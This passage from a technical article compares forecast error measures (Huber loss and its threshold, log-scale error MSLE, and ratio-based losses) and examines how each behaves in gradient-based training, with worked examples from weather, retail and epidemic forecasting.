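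The Sydney p-values deserve some caution. Taggart treated successive days as independent, which he calls a simplifying assumption. He also had to assume that the forecasters were aiming at the Huber mean, although they had not been asked to. The official forecasts may have scored better partly because the meteorologists' habits happened to suit the measure.

### Choosing the threshold

The usual choice of δ is 1.345 standard deviations of the errors, which makes the Huber estimate 95% as efficient as the mean when the data are normal. *Enveloped Huber Regression* (2020) estimates this standard deviation by fitting a model that minimizes absolute error and dividing its median absolute error by 0.6745, a conversion that assumes normal errors. Multiplying the result by 1.345 makes δ about twice the median absolute error.

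The 95% is a convention. *Huber means on Riemannian manifolds* (2024), which extends the method to data on curved spaces, still picks the smallest threshold that reaches it. Loh's formulas for the variance and the best threshold show what other choices would mean:

| δ, in standard deviations | Efficiency on clean normal data | Contamination for which this δ is best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 79% | 44% |
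| 1 | 90% | 14% |
| 1.345 | 95% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 99% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 99.96% | 0.03% |

These figures are for estimating a center. They are somewhat useful to an evaluator who worries about faulty records, but they are unrelated to the consequences of forecast errors. The Bureau of Meteorology based its 3°C threshold on those consequences, so it would match these figures only by coincidence.

Taggart and colleagues tested Huber loss as protection against faulty records. They simulated two forecasting systems whose errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1. System A had no bias, and system B's forecasts were 0.5 too high on average. They measured how often a test on two years of daily forecasts would show that A was better, first with clean records and then with a 3% chance each day that the record was 5 too high. They set δ to 1.5, since most errors were smaller than that and the faults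 were much larger.

| Measure | Clean records | With faulty records |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 92% | 22% |
| Absolute error | 90% | 75% |
| Huber loss (δ = 1.5) | 92% | 70% |

Squared error fails because the faults all favor B. On an ordinary day B's expected squared error is 0.25 higher than A's, but when the record is 5 too high, A's is 4.75 higher than B's. Three such days in a hundred cut A's expected lead from 0.25 to 0.10. Huber loss prevents most of this damage because it limits how far one record can move the gap between the two forecasts. Even so, it did slightly worse than absolute error on the faulty records and beat it by only two percentage points on the clean ones. The simulation is good evidence against using squared error on unchecked records, but it gives little reason to prefer Huber loss to MAE.

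The threshold δ is in the same unit as the data, which causes problems when one value is used for many series. With δ = 3, Huber loss is nearly proportional to absolute error for a product whose forecasts miss by hundreds of units, but it is half the squared error for a spare part whose forecasts never miss by more than 3. Dividing each series' errors by a typical error from its training data before applying a shared δ avoids the problem.

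Huber losses computed with different thresholds can't be compared. Reducing δ lowers the penalty for every error beyond the new threshold and doesn't raise any other penalty. For the same forecasts, B's mean loss is 3.9 with δ = 3 and 1.5 with δ = 1. A team that reports a lower Huber loss this year than last may have better forecasts or a smaller threshold.

Setting δ from the test errors is worse, because it can decide the result. With A and B, anyone who has seen the errors can make B win by choosing a δ below 1, or A by choosing one above it. This can happen without cheating if an evaluator applies the rule of thumb to each forecaster separately. A's median absolute error is 2, so A's threshold is about 4. B's median absolute error is 0, so B's threshold is 0, every penalty is 0, and B gets a perfect score despite the miss of 8. The evaluator should fix one δ for everybody before the test,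 from users' costs or from the errors of a simple benchmark on earlier data. The evaluator should publish δ with the scores and tell readers if the ranking changes at half or double that value.

### Explaining the Huber mean to users

The best forecast under Huber loss is harder to explain than a mean or a median. A mean is the long-run average, and a median is as likely to be too high as too low. For temperature forecasts with a threshold of 3°C, the best Huber forecast is the number at which the errors, clipped to ±3°C, average zero.

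Taggart argues that the Huber mean is the right number for people whose profits and losses are both capped. In an example by Taggart and colleagues, Joe decides each Friday whether to sell ice cream at a stadium the next afternoon. Selling costs $120 up front. Joe takes nothing at 17°C, and each extra degree brings in $40 until the cart is empty at 23°C, with takings of $240. The break-even temperature is therefore 20°C. Joe gains $40 for each degree above it and loses $40 for each degree below it, up to three degrees either way. To find his expected profit, subtract 20 from each possible temperature, clip the difference to ±3, take the average and multiply by $40. The result is positive exactly when the Huber mean with δ = 3 is above 20°C.

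The mean and the median can each lead Joe to the wrong decision. If there is an 80% chance of 19°C and a 20% chance of 26°C, the mean is 20.4°C, which suggests selling, but he would lose $8 on average. If there is a 70% chance of 19°C and a 30% chance of 25°C, the median is 19°C, which suggests staying at home, but he would make $8 on average by selling. The Huber mean is 19.75°C in the first case and 20.29°C in the second, and it leads to the right decision both times.

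Huber loss can also be read as the total cost of wrong decisions by sellers whose break-even temperatures lie between the forecast and the outcome. Each seller's cost is proportional to the distance between their break-even temperature and the outcome, up to a maximum of δ. If the forecast is 4°C out and δ is 3, the first three degrees add 4.5 and the fourth adds 3, for a total of 7.5, as in the formula. So δ is the distance from break-even at which gains and losses stop growing, and an evaluator can ask users what that distance is.

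This interpretation is valid, but it fits few people exactly. Joe's two caps are equal only because of the numbers in the example. If his cart were twice the size, his profits would keep growing up to nine degrees above break-even, while his losses would still stop growing at three degrees below, so he would need an asymmetric version of the Huber mean. Taggart suggests that the capped decision could represent the average user of a temperature forecast, but offers no evidence about how the public's costs vary.

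The Huber mean is hard to explain, but this often matters less than it seems. If the predictive distribution is symmetric, the Huber mean, the median and the mean are equal. If it isn't, the Huber mean is still within δ of a median, so "a middle value" is a fair description when δ is small. The measure used for internal comparisons can also differ from the one shown to the public. The Bureau of Meteorology's *Understanding forecast accuracy and verification* (2026) reports that the forecast for tomorrow's maximum temperature is within 2°C of the outcome 90% of the time, and the forecast for the minimum 84% of the time. These percentages are easy to understand, but they would be a bad measure for ranking forecasters because a miss of 3°C counts the same as a miss of 9°C.

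The complaint is stronger when people have to produce or combine the forecasts, because they need to know what quantity the number represents. Loveday and colleagues report that the bureau had this problem with wind speed. Its automated system was forecasting the median wind at a given time, while meteorologists were forecasting something closer to the peak within the hour, which suited wind warnings. The bureau resolved this by defining two forecasts, one for the expected wind speed at the stated time and one for the expected peak around it. Because both are means, Loveday and colleagues mainly use MSE to summarize performance. An organization that can define its forecasts this clearly has much less need for a compromise between the mean and the median.

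## Log-scale error (MSLE) and quantities that span a wide range

One Huber threshold can't suit both a product that sells 10 units a week and one that sells 10,000, and MSE is even less suitable for such a mixture. A forecast that is 10% too high on sales of 10 is off by 1 and adds 1 to the sum of squared errors. The same percentage error on sales of 10,000 is off by 1,000 and adds 1,000,000. The largest values therefore dominate an MSE pooled across products. Forecasting twice the true sales for each of 1,000 products that sell 10 units would add 100,000 in total, a tenth of what the single error on the large product adds.

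MAE narrows the gap to 1 against 1,000. That weighting is right if every unit of error costs the same amount of money, but wrong if the forecasts serve many users who each care about errors relative to the size of their own quantity, or if the evaluator wants the small series to affect the evaluation too.

### From differences to ratios

Unlike MSE, MSLE depends on the ratio (1 + x)/(1 + y), where x is the forecast and y the actual value. Forecasting 11 when the actual value is 10 gives an error of 0.0076, and forecasting 11,000 when it is 10,000 gives 0.0091. The second error is about 1.2 times the first, whereas under MSE it would be a million times as large.

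Logarithms make the most sense when forecasters are unsure even of the order of magnitude. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) gives the number of stars in the Milky Way as an example and treats getting the order of magnitude right as the forecaster's main task.

An RMSLE of 0.1 means misses of roughly 10%. It is better to convert larger scores back from the log scale. For example, an RMSLE of 0.4 corresponds to a typical miss by a factor of e^0.4, or about 1.5.

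Readers also need to know the base of the logarithm. *On Your Mark, Get Set, Predict!* (2024), which forecasts how far posts will spread online, uses log measures because popularity has a long upper tail, and takes its logarithms to base 2. This makes every MSLE 2.08 times as large as it would be with natural logarithms, so rankings stay the same but scores in the two bases aren't comparable. The paper also reports a "MAPE" (usually mean absolute percentage error) that it computes on the logarithms, after adding 2 to each value. If a post reaches 1,022 people and the forecast was 510, the two logarithms are 10 and 9, so this "percentage error" is 10%, although the forecast was about half the actual value.

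### The 1 inside the logarithm

The added 1 lets MSLE accept zeros, but it also changes the penalty for errors when values are small. The slope of ln(1 + y) is 1/(1 + y), so a small error e adds a penalty of about e²/(1 + y)². When y is close to zero, this is nearly the ordinary squared error instead of the squared percentage error. The table shows the penalty for forecasting double the actual value.

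| Actual | Forecast | Squared error | Squared log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.164 |
| 10 | 20 | 100 | 0.418 |
| 100 | 200 | 10,000 | 0.474 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.480 |

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, suggest as a rule of thumb that an added constant has a small effect on values more than 5 times the constant and a negligible effect on values more than 50 times it. The lower threshold is lenient for MSLE. When a forecast is double the actual value, the added 1 reduces the squared log error by 24% if the actual value is 5, and by 3% if it is 50.

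The 1 that MSLE adds before taking logs is one unit of the data, so changing the unit can reverse the ranking of two forecasters. Suppose a product sells 100 units in a quiet week and 10,000 in a busy one. Forecaster J predicts 150 and 10,000, and forecaster K predicts 100 and 13,000.

| Unit of the data | J's MSLE | K's MSLE | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single units | 0.081 | 0.034 | K |
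| Thousands | 0.001 | 0.029 | J |

In single units, J's 50% miss in the quiet week is the worst error. In thousands, the quiet week's sales are 0.1 and J's forecast is 0.15, both small compared with the added 1. Restating the data in thousands has the same effect as adding 1,000 instead of 1 to the original figures. Changing the unit also changes MSE, but it multiplies every forecaster's MSE by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

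The constant is a setting, like the threshold of Huber loss. Bosse and colleagues tried several values on forecasts of Covid-19 in European countries. With a constant of 0.001, the countries with the fewest cases had the most weight in the average. With a constant ten times the median count, the weights were close to those without a logarithm. They recommend plotting the scores by location for several constants and choosing the one whose weights match the user's priorities. As with Huber loss, an evaluator should choose the constant before seeing which forecaster scores best.

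### Does MSLE penalize low forecasts more?

PerMetrics warns that MSLE penalizes a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high. *Forecasting Player Behavioral Data and Simulating in-Game Events* (2017) and *A Comprehensive Survey of Regression Based Loss Functions for Time Series Forecasting* (2022) repeat the claim. It is true for errors of the same size in units. For errors by the same factor, it is false. With an actual value of 1,000, the penalties are:

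| Forecast | Error | Squared log error |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 400 too low | 0.260 |
| 1,400 | 400 too high | 0.113 |
| 500 | half the actual | 0.479 |
| 2,000 | double the actual | 0.480 |

When the actual value is 1,000, a forecast of 600 has more than twice the squared log error of a forecast of 1,400, because 600 is further from 1,000 as a ratio. For an error of any size d around an actual value y, the low forecast has the larger log error. The product (1 + y + d)(1 + y − d) equals (1 + y)² − d², which is less than (1 + y)², so the high forecast is always closer to the actual value as a ratio.

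A forecast of double the actual value gets a slightly larger penalty than a forecast of half, which goes against the claim. The difference becomes large for small values. If the actual value is 2, the penalty is 0.261 for a forecast of 4 and 0.164 for a forecast of 1.

The penalty for a low forecast is also limited if the quantity can't be negative. For an actual value of 1,000, the lowest possible forecast is zero, which gives a penalty of 47.7. A high forecast reaches the same penalty at about 1,002,000, and the penalty keeps growing without limit above that.

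### The best forecast under MSLE

Minimizing MSLE leads to forecasts below the mean, so someone who believed the claim might choose the wrong measure when trying to discourage low forecasts, perhaps because running out of stock is expensive.

The derivation reuses the one for squared error. Write E[ ] for the average over the predictive distribution of the outcome Y. MSLE is the squared error of ln(1 + x) as a forecast of ln(1 + Y), so the expected score is

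[ln(1 + x) − E[ln(1 + Y)]]² + variance of ln(1 + Y)

Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when

x = exp(E[ln(1 + Y)]) − 1

Hewamalage and colleagues describe log errors as optimizing for the geometric mean. Because MSLE adds 1 before taking logs, its best forecast is the geometric mean of 1 + Y, minus 1. The difference matters when some outcomes are zero. For the earlier product that sells nothing on 60% of days and 30 units otherwise, the geometric mean of sales is zero, while the best forecast under MSLE is 2.95.

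The target can't exceed the mean μ because the logarithm curves downward and so never rises above its tangent lines. The tangent at μ gives

ln(1 + Y) ≤ ln(1 + μ) + (Y − μ)/(1 + μ)

The last term averages to zero, which leaves E[ln(1 + Y)] ≤ ln(1 + μ). The two sides are equal only if the outcome is certain.

This is compatible with the heavier penalty for being 400 units too low, because that comparison fixes the actual value at 1,000 and varies the forecast, whereas a forecaster fixes the forecast and the outcome may vary. Suppose the outcome is equally likely to be 600 or 1,400, and the forecast is the mean, 1,000. If the outcome is 600, the forecast is 400 too high and the penalty is 0.260. If it is 1,400, the forecast is 400 too low and the penalty is 0.113. Since the penalty is now larger when the forecast is too high, a forecast below the mean does better. The best choice is 917, which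 reduces the expected penalty from 0.187 to 0.179.

The unit of the data affects this target as well as the score. Suppose sales follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1,000 units and a median of 693. The best forecast under MSLE is 565 units (below the median) if the data are in single units and 815 units (above the median) if they are in thousands.

### Totals and retransformation

Forecasts below the mean do the most harm when someone adds up many of them. If ln(1 + Y) is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, then 1 plus the MSLE target is e^m, and 1 plus the mean is e^(m + s²/2). The ratio of the first to the second is e^(−s²/2). The middle column of the table gives a factor such that about two thirds of the values of 1 + Y fall between e^m divided by the factor and e^m multiplied by it.

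| s | Typical factor | (1 + target) ÷ (1 + mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 88% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 61% |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 32% |

For 100 stores that each sell 999 units on average with s = 1, the best forecasts under MSLE add up to about 60,600, while expected total sales are 99,900. This shortfall is negligible when forecasts are usually within 20% of actual sales, but large when they are often wrong by a factor of three.

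Slow-selling products have the same problem. In the earlier example of a shop with 1,000 products that each sell 0.3 units a day on average, the forecasts that minimize expected MSLE add up to 216 units a day, while expected sales are 300.

Forecasters can end up with this target without choosing MSLE. A common approach is to fit a model to the logarithms of the data by least squares and then convert its forecasts back. A 2010 post on R-bloggers, a site that collects articles about the R programming language, explains that the converted forecast is the median if the errors are symmetric on the log scale, and that it must be adjusted to give the mean. According to the post, the median is suitable in most situations, but one exception is product forecasts that must sum to a total.

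If L is the model's forecast of ln(1 + Y), simple conversion gives e^L − 1. If the log errors are normal with variance s², the adjusted forecast is e^(L + s²/2) − 1. In 1983, the statistician Naihua Duan proposed the smearing estimator, which doesn't assume normal errors. It divides 1 + y by the fitted e^L for each past observation, averages these ratios, multiplies the new e^L by the average, and subtracts 1.

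Suppose that on three past days 1 + y was half the fitted value, equal to it and double it. The average ratio is (0.5 + 1 + 2)/3, or about 1.167. If e^L is 120 for tomorrow, simple conversion gives a forecast of 119 and smearing gives 139.

Smearing applies one factor to every forecast, which assumes that log errors are equally spread at every level, but small counts usually vary more in relative terms than large ones. A single faulty record can also distort the factor. If 99 ratios are 1 and a typing mistake makes the hundredth 1,000, the factor rises from 1 to about 11.

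Even a perfect correction makes the MSLE worse, because it moves the forecast away from the value that minimizes the expected MSLE. Multiplying e^L by a factor S shifts the log forecast by ln S, which adds (ln S)² to the expected score. In the three-day example, the MSLE rises from 0.320 to 0.344. For normal log errors with s = 1, the correction raises the expected MSLE by 25% and lowers the expected MSE by about 8%. A team that applies the correction to get its totals right but checks the result with MSLE will wrongly conclude that the correction failed.

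### Groceries and bicycles

Log measures are popular in contests on Kaggle, a website where companies set forecasting problems for the public. Bojer and Meldgaard (2020), in *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*, reviewed six contests from 2014 to 2018, and three of them used RMSLE or a weighted version of it. The largest was for Corporación Favorita, a grocery chain in Ecuador. Entrants forecast daily unit sales up to 16 days ahead for about 210,000 combinations of product and store. Bojer (2019), in *Learnings from Kaggle Forecasting Competitions*, gives the measure as

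√( Σ w [ln(1 + x) − ln(1 + y)]² / Σ w )

where the weight w is 1.25 for perishable products and 1 for the rest.

With this many series, the best-selling products would have dominated a pooled MSE, so a log measure suits a contest about forecasting skill across the whole range. It is less suitable for deciding how much stock to order. Bojer and Meldgaard found that more than 98% of the series were intermittent to some degree, meaning they had periods with no sales. An entrant who wanted the best score had to forecast below the mean for such products, so a warehouse that added up the winning forecasts to set its orders would probably have ordered too little. The weights don't correct this, because they make errors on milk count 25% more than errors on tinned food whether the forecast is too high or too low.

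An earlier contest asked entrants to predict the number of bicycles rented each hour from Capital Bikeshare in the Washington area. O'Reilly's *Root Mean Squared Log Error*, a passage from a machine learning textbook, uses the contest as an example of when RMSLE is helpful, because the target has a wide range and percentage errors matter more than absolute ones. Kang (2015), in *Learning to Predict Demand in a Transport-Resource Sharing Task*, similarly argues that logarithms stop errors at peak hours from dominating, but concludes that the measure overcompensates.

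Between 2 and 4 a.m., the median demand was six bicycles an hour. Kang points out that forecasting 4 rentals when there are 2 gives a log error of 0.511, while forecasting 1,200 when there are 1,000 gives 0.182. After squaring, the first error counts about eight times as much as the second, although the first forecast is off by only 2 bicycles and the second by 200. In a test on 2,177 hours, Kang's model had an average absolute log error of 0.32 in the 612 hours with fewer than 54 rentals, and 0.15 in the others. Those 612 hours were 28% of the total but accounted for about 45% of the absolute log error.

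The measure also affected what Kang worked on. Three of the new variables described the hours after midnight and whether the days before and after were working days. They improved the RMSLE from 0.411 to 0.407, which would have raised the entry from 357th to 285th of 3,252 teams. Kang reports that scores varied by about 0.005 between random runs of the same model, so this gain may be luck. Even if it is real, it would not help an operator that needs enough bicycles at 8 a.m. Kang recommends giving busy hours more weight or modeling them separately.

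Kang also noticed that the model tended to forecast too high when the count was low. This isn't good evidence of a fault in the model, because Kang sorted the hours by their outcomes. Any sensible forecast would be too high for most hours that turn out unusually quiet.

### Epidemic forecasts

Bosse and colleagues have a better reason for using logarithms, which is that epidemics grow by multiplication. If there are y₀ cases now and they grow at an average rate r for t weeks, there will be y₀e^(rt) cases, so the size of a forecast's log error is t times the size of its error in the growth rate. The ordinary error is larger when a forecaster overestimates the growth rate than when they underestimate it by the same amount. Suppose 1,000 weekly cases grow at a rate of 0.2 for four weeks and reach 2,226. A forecaster who expects a rate of 0.1 predicts 1,492 and is 734 too low, while one who expects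 0.3 predicts 3,320 and is 1,095 too high. Both are wrong about the growth rate by 0.1, so over four weeks both have a log error of 0.4.

They also wanted each country and week to have a similar influence on the average. Taking logarithms achieves this if the typical error is proportional to the quantity. For forecasts of Covid-19 cases and deaths in Europe, the typical score grew as the median forecast raised to a power between 0.83 and 0.89. This is closer to 1, the power that suits a logarithm, than to 0.5, which suits a square root. The logarithm was therefore the better choice, though it gave small counts slightly too much weight.

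The researchers rescored forecasts from seven models for 32 locations, made between March 2021 and December 2022, after adding 1 to every count and taking logarithms. The models' ranking for a single country and week mostly stayed the same, but their average scores changed considerably because different weeks and countries now contributed most to the averages. On the original scale, the worst scores came from forecasts that cases would keep rising after a peak. Taking logarithms increased the relative penalty for missing the start of a new wave, when numbers were still low.

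The Hub's ensemble, which combines the forecasts of many teams, ranked first with and without the log transformation. Among the case forecasts, the ILM-EKF model's relative score improved on the log scale, because the model tended to overshoot and logarithms penalize overshooting less. The simple baseline model did worse on that scale, because it often gave a substantial probability to zero cases, and a range that includes zero is extremely wide after taking logs.

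These results don't carry over directly to MSLE, because Bosse and colleagues used the weighted interval score, which extends absolute error to a whole predictive distribution. Taking logarithms changes how much each case counts under both absolute and squared error, but it changes the forecast's target only under squared error. An evaluator who wants relative errors without a new target that depends on the unit can average the absolute log errors instead of the squared ones, although the added 1 will still affect the scores.

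In earlier work cited by Bosse and colleagues, Bracher and colleagues argue that places with many cases should dominate the average because they matter most for public health. A hospital planner would probably agree, while an official watching for the next wave might prefer the log score, which counts small outbreaks as much as large ones. Bosse and colleagues recommend reporting the log score alongside the ordinary one.

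### Other losses based on ratios

MSLE belongs to a family of losses that depend only on the ratio (x + c)/(y + c), for some constant c ≥ 0. Helgerth and Christmann (2026) study the whole family in *Ratio-based Loss Functions*. Their motivating example is a drug dose that depends on body weight. A 2 kg error hardly matters for an 80 kg adult, but an 8 kg child recorded as weighing 10 kg gets 25% too much medicine.

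When c is zero, the penalty is the same in any unit. Helgerth and Christmann also define a property they call ratio-symmetry, which means that forecasting λ times the actual value costs the same as forecasting 1/λ times it. The squared log ratio has this property, but the percentage error doesn't:

| Penalty (c = 0) | Forecast a tenth of actual | Half | Double | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared log ratio | 5.30 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 5.30 |
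| Error ÷ actual | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 9 |
| Error ÷ forecast | 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Product of the two | 8.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8.1 |

Dividing the absolute error by the actual value caps the penalty for low forecasts at 1, which is why a forecast of 2 for a die had the lowest expected percentage error. Dividing by the forecast instead caps the penalty for high forecasts, which is why the optimist scored best on relative error in Gneiting's simulation. The product of the two errors, like the squared log ratio, gives the same penalty for forecasts that are too high or too low by the same factor, but it grows faster for large misses.

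A symmetric penalty isn't always desirable. Helgerth and Christmann give the example of heart attacks, where a missed case is worse than a false alarm, and propose weighting overprediction and underprediction separately. They also propose a Huber version of the squared log ratio, which is quadratic for errors up to a chosen factor and linear in the logarithm beyond it. With a factor of 3 and 1 added to both forecast and recorded value, the penalty for forecasting 102 when the recorded value is 0 would be 9.0 instead of 21.5. This version limits the damage from false zeros, to which MSLE is particularly vulnerable, and users can understand a threshold such as "three times too high".

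The added constant c also causes a problem for models that keep forecasts positive by producing a number t and forecasting e^t. When c is zero, the squared log penalty is (t − ln y)², which is a parabola in t. When c is above zero, the curve flattens as t falls, because the forecast approaches zero and the penalty approaches a fixed limit. Helgerth and Christmann prove that no penalty in the family is convex in this setting unless c is zero, but c must be above zero if the data contain zeros. Modeling ln(1 + x) directly, as Kang did, makes the penalty a parabola again, but some types of model may then forecast slightly negative sales.

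## How each measure behaves when a model is trained on it

Most training methods use the slope of the penalty, while evaluation uses only its size. A flat stretch of the penalty curve, like the one Helgerth and Christmann describe for log ratios with an added constant, can therefore nearly stop training, although it does no harm when the measure is used only for evaluation.

### Gradient descent

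Gradient descent is the usual way to fit a large model. The training program starts with rough values for the model's parameters and uses them to forecast a batch of past outcomes. It then calculates the gradient, which is how fast the average penalty rises as each parameter rises, and moves every parameter a little way in the direction that lowers the penalty:

new value = old value − η × gradient

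The learning rate, η, controls the length of the step. The program repeats the step with new batches, often many thousands of times. For a single forecast, a parameter's gradient is the slope of the penalty with respect to the forecast, multiplied by the slope of the forecast with respect to the parameter. Only the first slope depends on which loss is used.

For a forecast x, an actual value y and an error e = x − y, the slopes are:

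- **Squared error:** 2e.
- **Absolute error:** +1 if the forecast is too high and −1 if it is too low. There is no slope at an error of exactly zero, where software normally uses 0.
- **Huber loss:** e, clipped to the range from −δ to δ.
- **Squared log error:** 2[ln(1 + x) − ln(1 + y)]/(1 + x). The division by 1 + x appears because that is how slowly ln(1 + x) rises when x is large.

The table gives the slopes for forecasts that are too high. The slope of the squared log error also depends on the actual value, so its column assumes an actual value of 10.

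| Error | Squared error | Absolute error | Huber loss (δ = 3) | Squared log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0016 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.0145 |
| 10 | 20 | 1 | 3 | 0.0616 |
| 100 | 200 | 1 | 3 | 0.0417 |

Only the relative sizes of the slopes within each column matter, because multiplying a loss's slopes by ten and dividing the learning rate η by ten leaves the training unchanged.

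### Large errors dominate, small errors jitter

Suppose 31 forecasts in a batch of 32 are too high by 1 and the other is too high by 100. If a parameter affects all the forecasts equally, the large error contributes 76% of that parameter's gradient under squared error, 9% under Huber loss with δ = 3, and 3% under absolute error. Optimizers such as Adam rescale each step by the typical size of recent gradients, but this doesn't change each error's share of the batch's gradient.

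*Alternate loss functions and regression models that achieve robustness to outliers* (Noel, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) shows how far outliers can distort a straight line fitted by gradient descent. The data were 1,000 points scattered around y = 2x + 3, plus 500 outliers, a third of the total, clustered about 25 units below the line. With squared error, the fitted slope was off by 53% and the intercept by 204%. Huber loss reduced these errors to 23% and 94%, which is still poor.

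Absolute error has the opposite problem, because its slope doesn't shrink as the forecast improves. Suppose the actual value is 100, the first forecast is 98.8, and gradient descent adjusts the forecast directly with a learning rate of 0.5. Under absolute error, the forecast moves to 99.3, then 99.8, then alternates between 100.3 and 99.8 forever. Under Huber loss with the same learning rate, the error halves at every step. The usual fix for absolute error is to reduce the learning rate as training goes on.

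Some methods also use the loss's curvature, the rate at which its slope changes. Newton's method moves a forecast by the slope divided by the curvature. For squared error this is 2e/2 = e, so a single step takes the forecast to the actual value. Absolute error has zero curvature except at zero error, where curvature is undefined, so the division fails. Huber loss has a curvature of 1 for errors smaller than the threshold and 0 for larger ones, so Newton's method can work on a batch if enough of the errors in it are small.

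Huber loss is therefore a good remedy for both problems only if δ is small enough to limit the effect of large errors and large enough that most other errors are still squared.

### Smooth alternatives to absolute error

The slope of Huber loss has a kink at the threshold, so its curvature jumps there. Noel and colleagues compared it with three losses that have no kinks:

- **Log-cosh:** ln(cosh e)
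- **Square-root loss:** √(e² + ε), where ε is a small positive number
- **Smooth absolute error:** e × tanh(e/α), where α sets the width of the rounded part

All three are rounded near zero and close to a straight line for large errors. Noel and colleagues propose the square-root loss and the smooth absolute error, and cite as an advantage that both converge to |e| for large errors, while log-cosh and Huber loss stay a fixed distance below it. That fixed distance can't affect training, because subtracting a constant from a loss doesn't change its gradient.

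Newton's method can fail even when the loss is smooth. The square-root loss has positive curvature everywhere, but with ε = 0.01 its curvature at an error of 1 is only about 0.01. A Newton step from there moves the forecast by 101, which changes the error from 1 to −100. The step shrinks the error only if its magnitude is already below 0.1.

In the straight-line test, the smooth absolute error gave by far the best result, with errors of 5% in the slope and 21% in the intercept. Noel and colleagues attribute the robustness of both new losses to their closeness to absolute error. That can't be the whole explanation, because the square-root loss, which can be made arbitrarily close to absolute error, had errors of 20% and 79%, hardly better than log-cosh (22% and 84%).

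### RMSE takes different steps from MSE

MSE and RMSE have the same minimum when a program calculates them over all the training data at once. Their gradients always point the same way but differ in size:

gradient of RMSE = gradient of MSE ÷ (2 × RMSE)

With the same learning rate, a step under RMSE is a twentieth as long as one under MSE when the RMSE is 10, and five times as long when it is 0.1. This makes RMSE less sensitive to the unit of the data, but switching between the two requires a new learning rate.

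MSE and RMSE no longer share a minimum when the program calculates a separate RMSE for each batch, as it usually does. With a batch of one forecast, √(e²) is just |e|, so training on RMSE is the same as training on absolute error. For the product that sells nothing on 60% of days and 30 units otherwise, the best constant forecast is 0 with batches of one day, about 8.1 with batches of two, and close to the mean of 12 with very large batches. Training on MSE avoids the problem because the average of the batch MSEs equals the MSE of the whole dataset if the batches are equally large.

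### Log errors and forecasts that are far too high

In the table of slopes, the squared log error has a smaller slope for an error of 100 than for an error of 10. Its curvature shows why:

curvature = 2[1 − ln((1 + x)/(1 + y))]/(1 + x)²

This is positive only while the logarithm is below 1, which means that 1 + x is less than e (about 2.72) times 1 + y. Beyond that point the penalty is no longer convex, and it keeps rising but ever more slowly.

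When the actual value is 10, the slope of MSLE above that value is steepest at a forecast of 28.9, where it is 0.067. At a forecast of 10,000 it is only 0.0014, so one step with a learning rate of 1 would lower the forecast by about a thousandth of a unit. At a forecast of 0 the slope is −4.8, about 3,500 times as steep as at 10,000. No single learning rate suits both cases, and a model whose initial forecasts are far too high may hardly improve.

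The usual remedy is to train on transformed values. The program replaces each actual value with ln(1 + y), the model produces a number t as its forecast of that logarithm, and the loss is the ordinary squared error:

penalty = [t − ln(1 + y)]²

The final forecast is x = exp(t) − 1. The slope with respect to t is now 2[t − ln(1 + y)], and the curvature is always 2. For an actual value of 10, the slope is 13.6 when the forecast is 10,000 and −4.8 when it is 0, so the worse forecast gets the larger correction. This happens because a small rise in t raises x by 1 + x times as much, which cancels the division by 1 + x in the slope with respect to x.

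The penalty for any given forecast is unchanged, so a very flexible model has the same best forecasts either way, and they are still below the mean. A simple model changes more. If t rises in a straight line with temperature, each extra degree multiplies 1 + x by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed number of sales.

Helgerth and Christmann show that other ratio penalties become convex, without any added constant, when a model produces t and forecasts exp(t). One is the product of the two relative errors, x/y + y/x − 2, where x is the forecast and y is the actual value. Its slope with respect to t is x/y − y/x, which is about 100 when the forecast is 100 times too high, compared with 9.2 for the squared log ratio. This penalty is easy to optimize in theory, but a few very large errors can dominate a batch. Helgerth and Christmann also prove that convexity is impossible for a quantity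 with an upper limit, such as the share of seats sold, if the model uses the standard S-shaped logistic curve to keep its forecasts between 0 and 1.

### Should the training loss match the measure?

A model trained on squared error learns to predict the mean, and one trained on absolute error learns to predict the median, so each is at a disadvantage when judged by the other measure.

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025) ran a fairly clean test in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*. They continued training the AI weather model GraphCast on squared error and, separately, on absolute error, with the same data and schedule. They then grouped forecasts from nine start times and scored each group with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which equals the absolute error when a group has only one member. The version trained on absolute error did better in all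 twelve comparisons (four weather variables at three lead times), by 0.2 to 5%. The jitter that absolute error can cause in training evidently did no serious harm here, perhaps because the learning rate fell 200-fold during the first stage.

Tiny-TSM is a more ambiguous case. Birkel (2025), in *Tiny-TSM*, trained this small general-purpose forecasting model, with 23 million parameters, on Huber loss. He compared it with nine other models on the non-financial datasets of a public benchmark, dividing each model's error by that of a simple seasonal forecast. These are the results for the four models with the lowest MSE:

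| Model | Relative MSE | Relative MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny-TSM | 0.541 | 0.731 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.542 | 0.697 |
| Moirai-2 | 0.588 | 0.724 |
| TiRex | 0.594 | 0.723 |

Tiny-TSM ranked first on MSE, by a negligible margin, but fourth on MAE. Birkel explains that Huber loss suits forecasts of the mean and is less suitable for other measures. That is plausible if most errors were below the threshold, which he doesn't state. Some competitors, such as TiRex, forecast quantiles and can supply a median directly. But the table can't show how much the loss contributed, because the models also differ in data, size and design, and Birkel credits other techniques for much of Tiny-TSM's success at longer horizons.

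Training on a loss other than the measure used for scoring can also improve the score. In *Learning to Advect*, Pereira, Gaudreault and colleagues (2026) trained two coarse versions of a weather model called PARADIS that differed only in their loss. One used squared error, and the other used a "reversed" Huber loss, which is roughly linear for small errors and quadratic for large ones. The reversed Huber version matched or beat the squared-error version on RMSE for the variables they tested, at up to ten days ahead. The clearest gain was in temperature near the ground after about four days.

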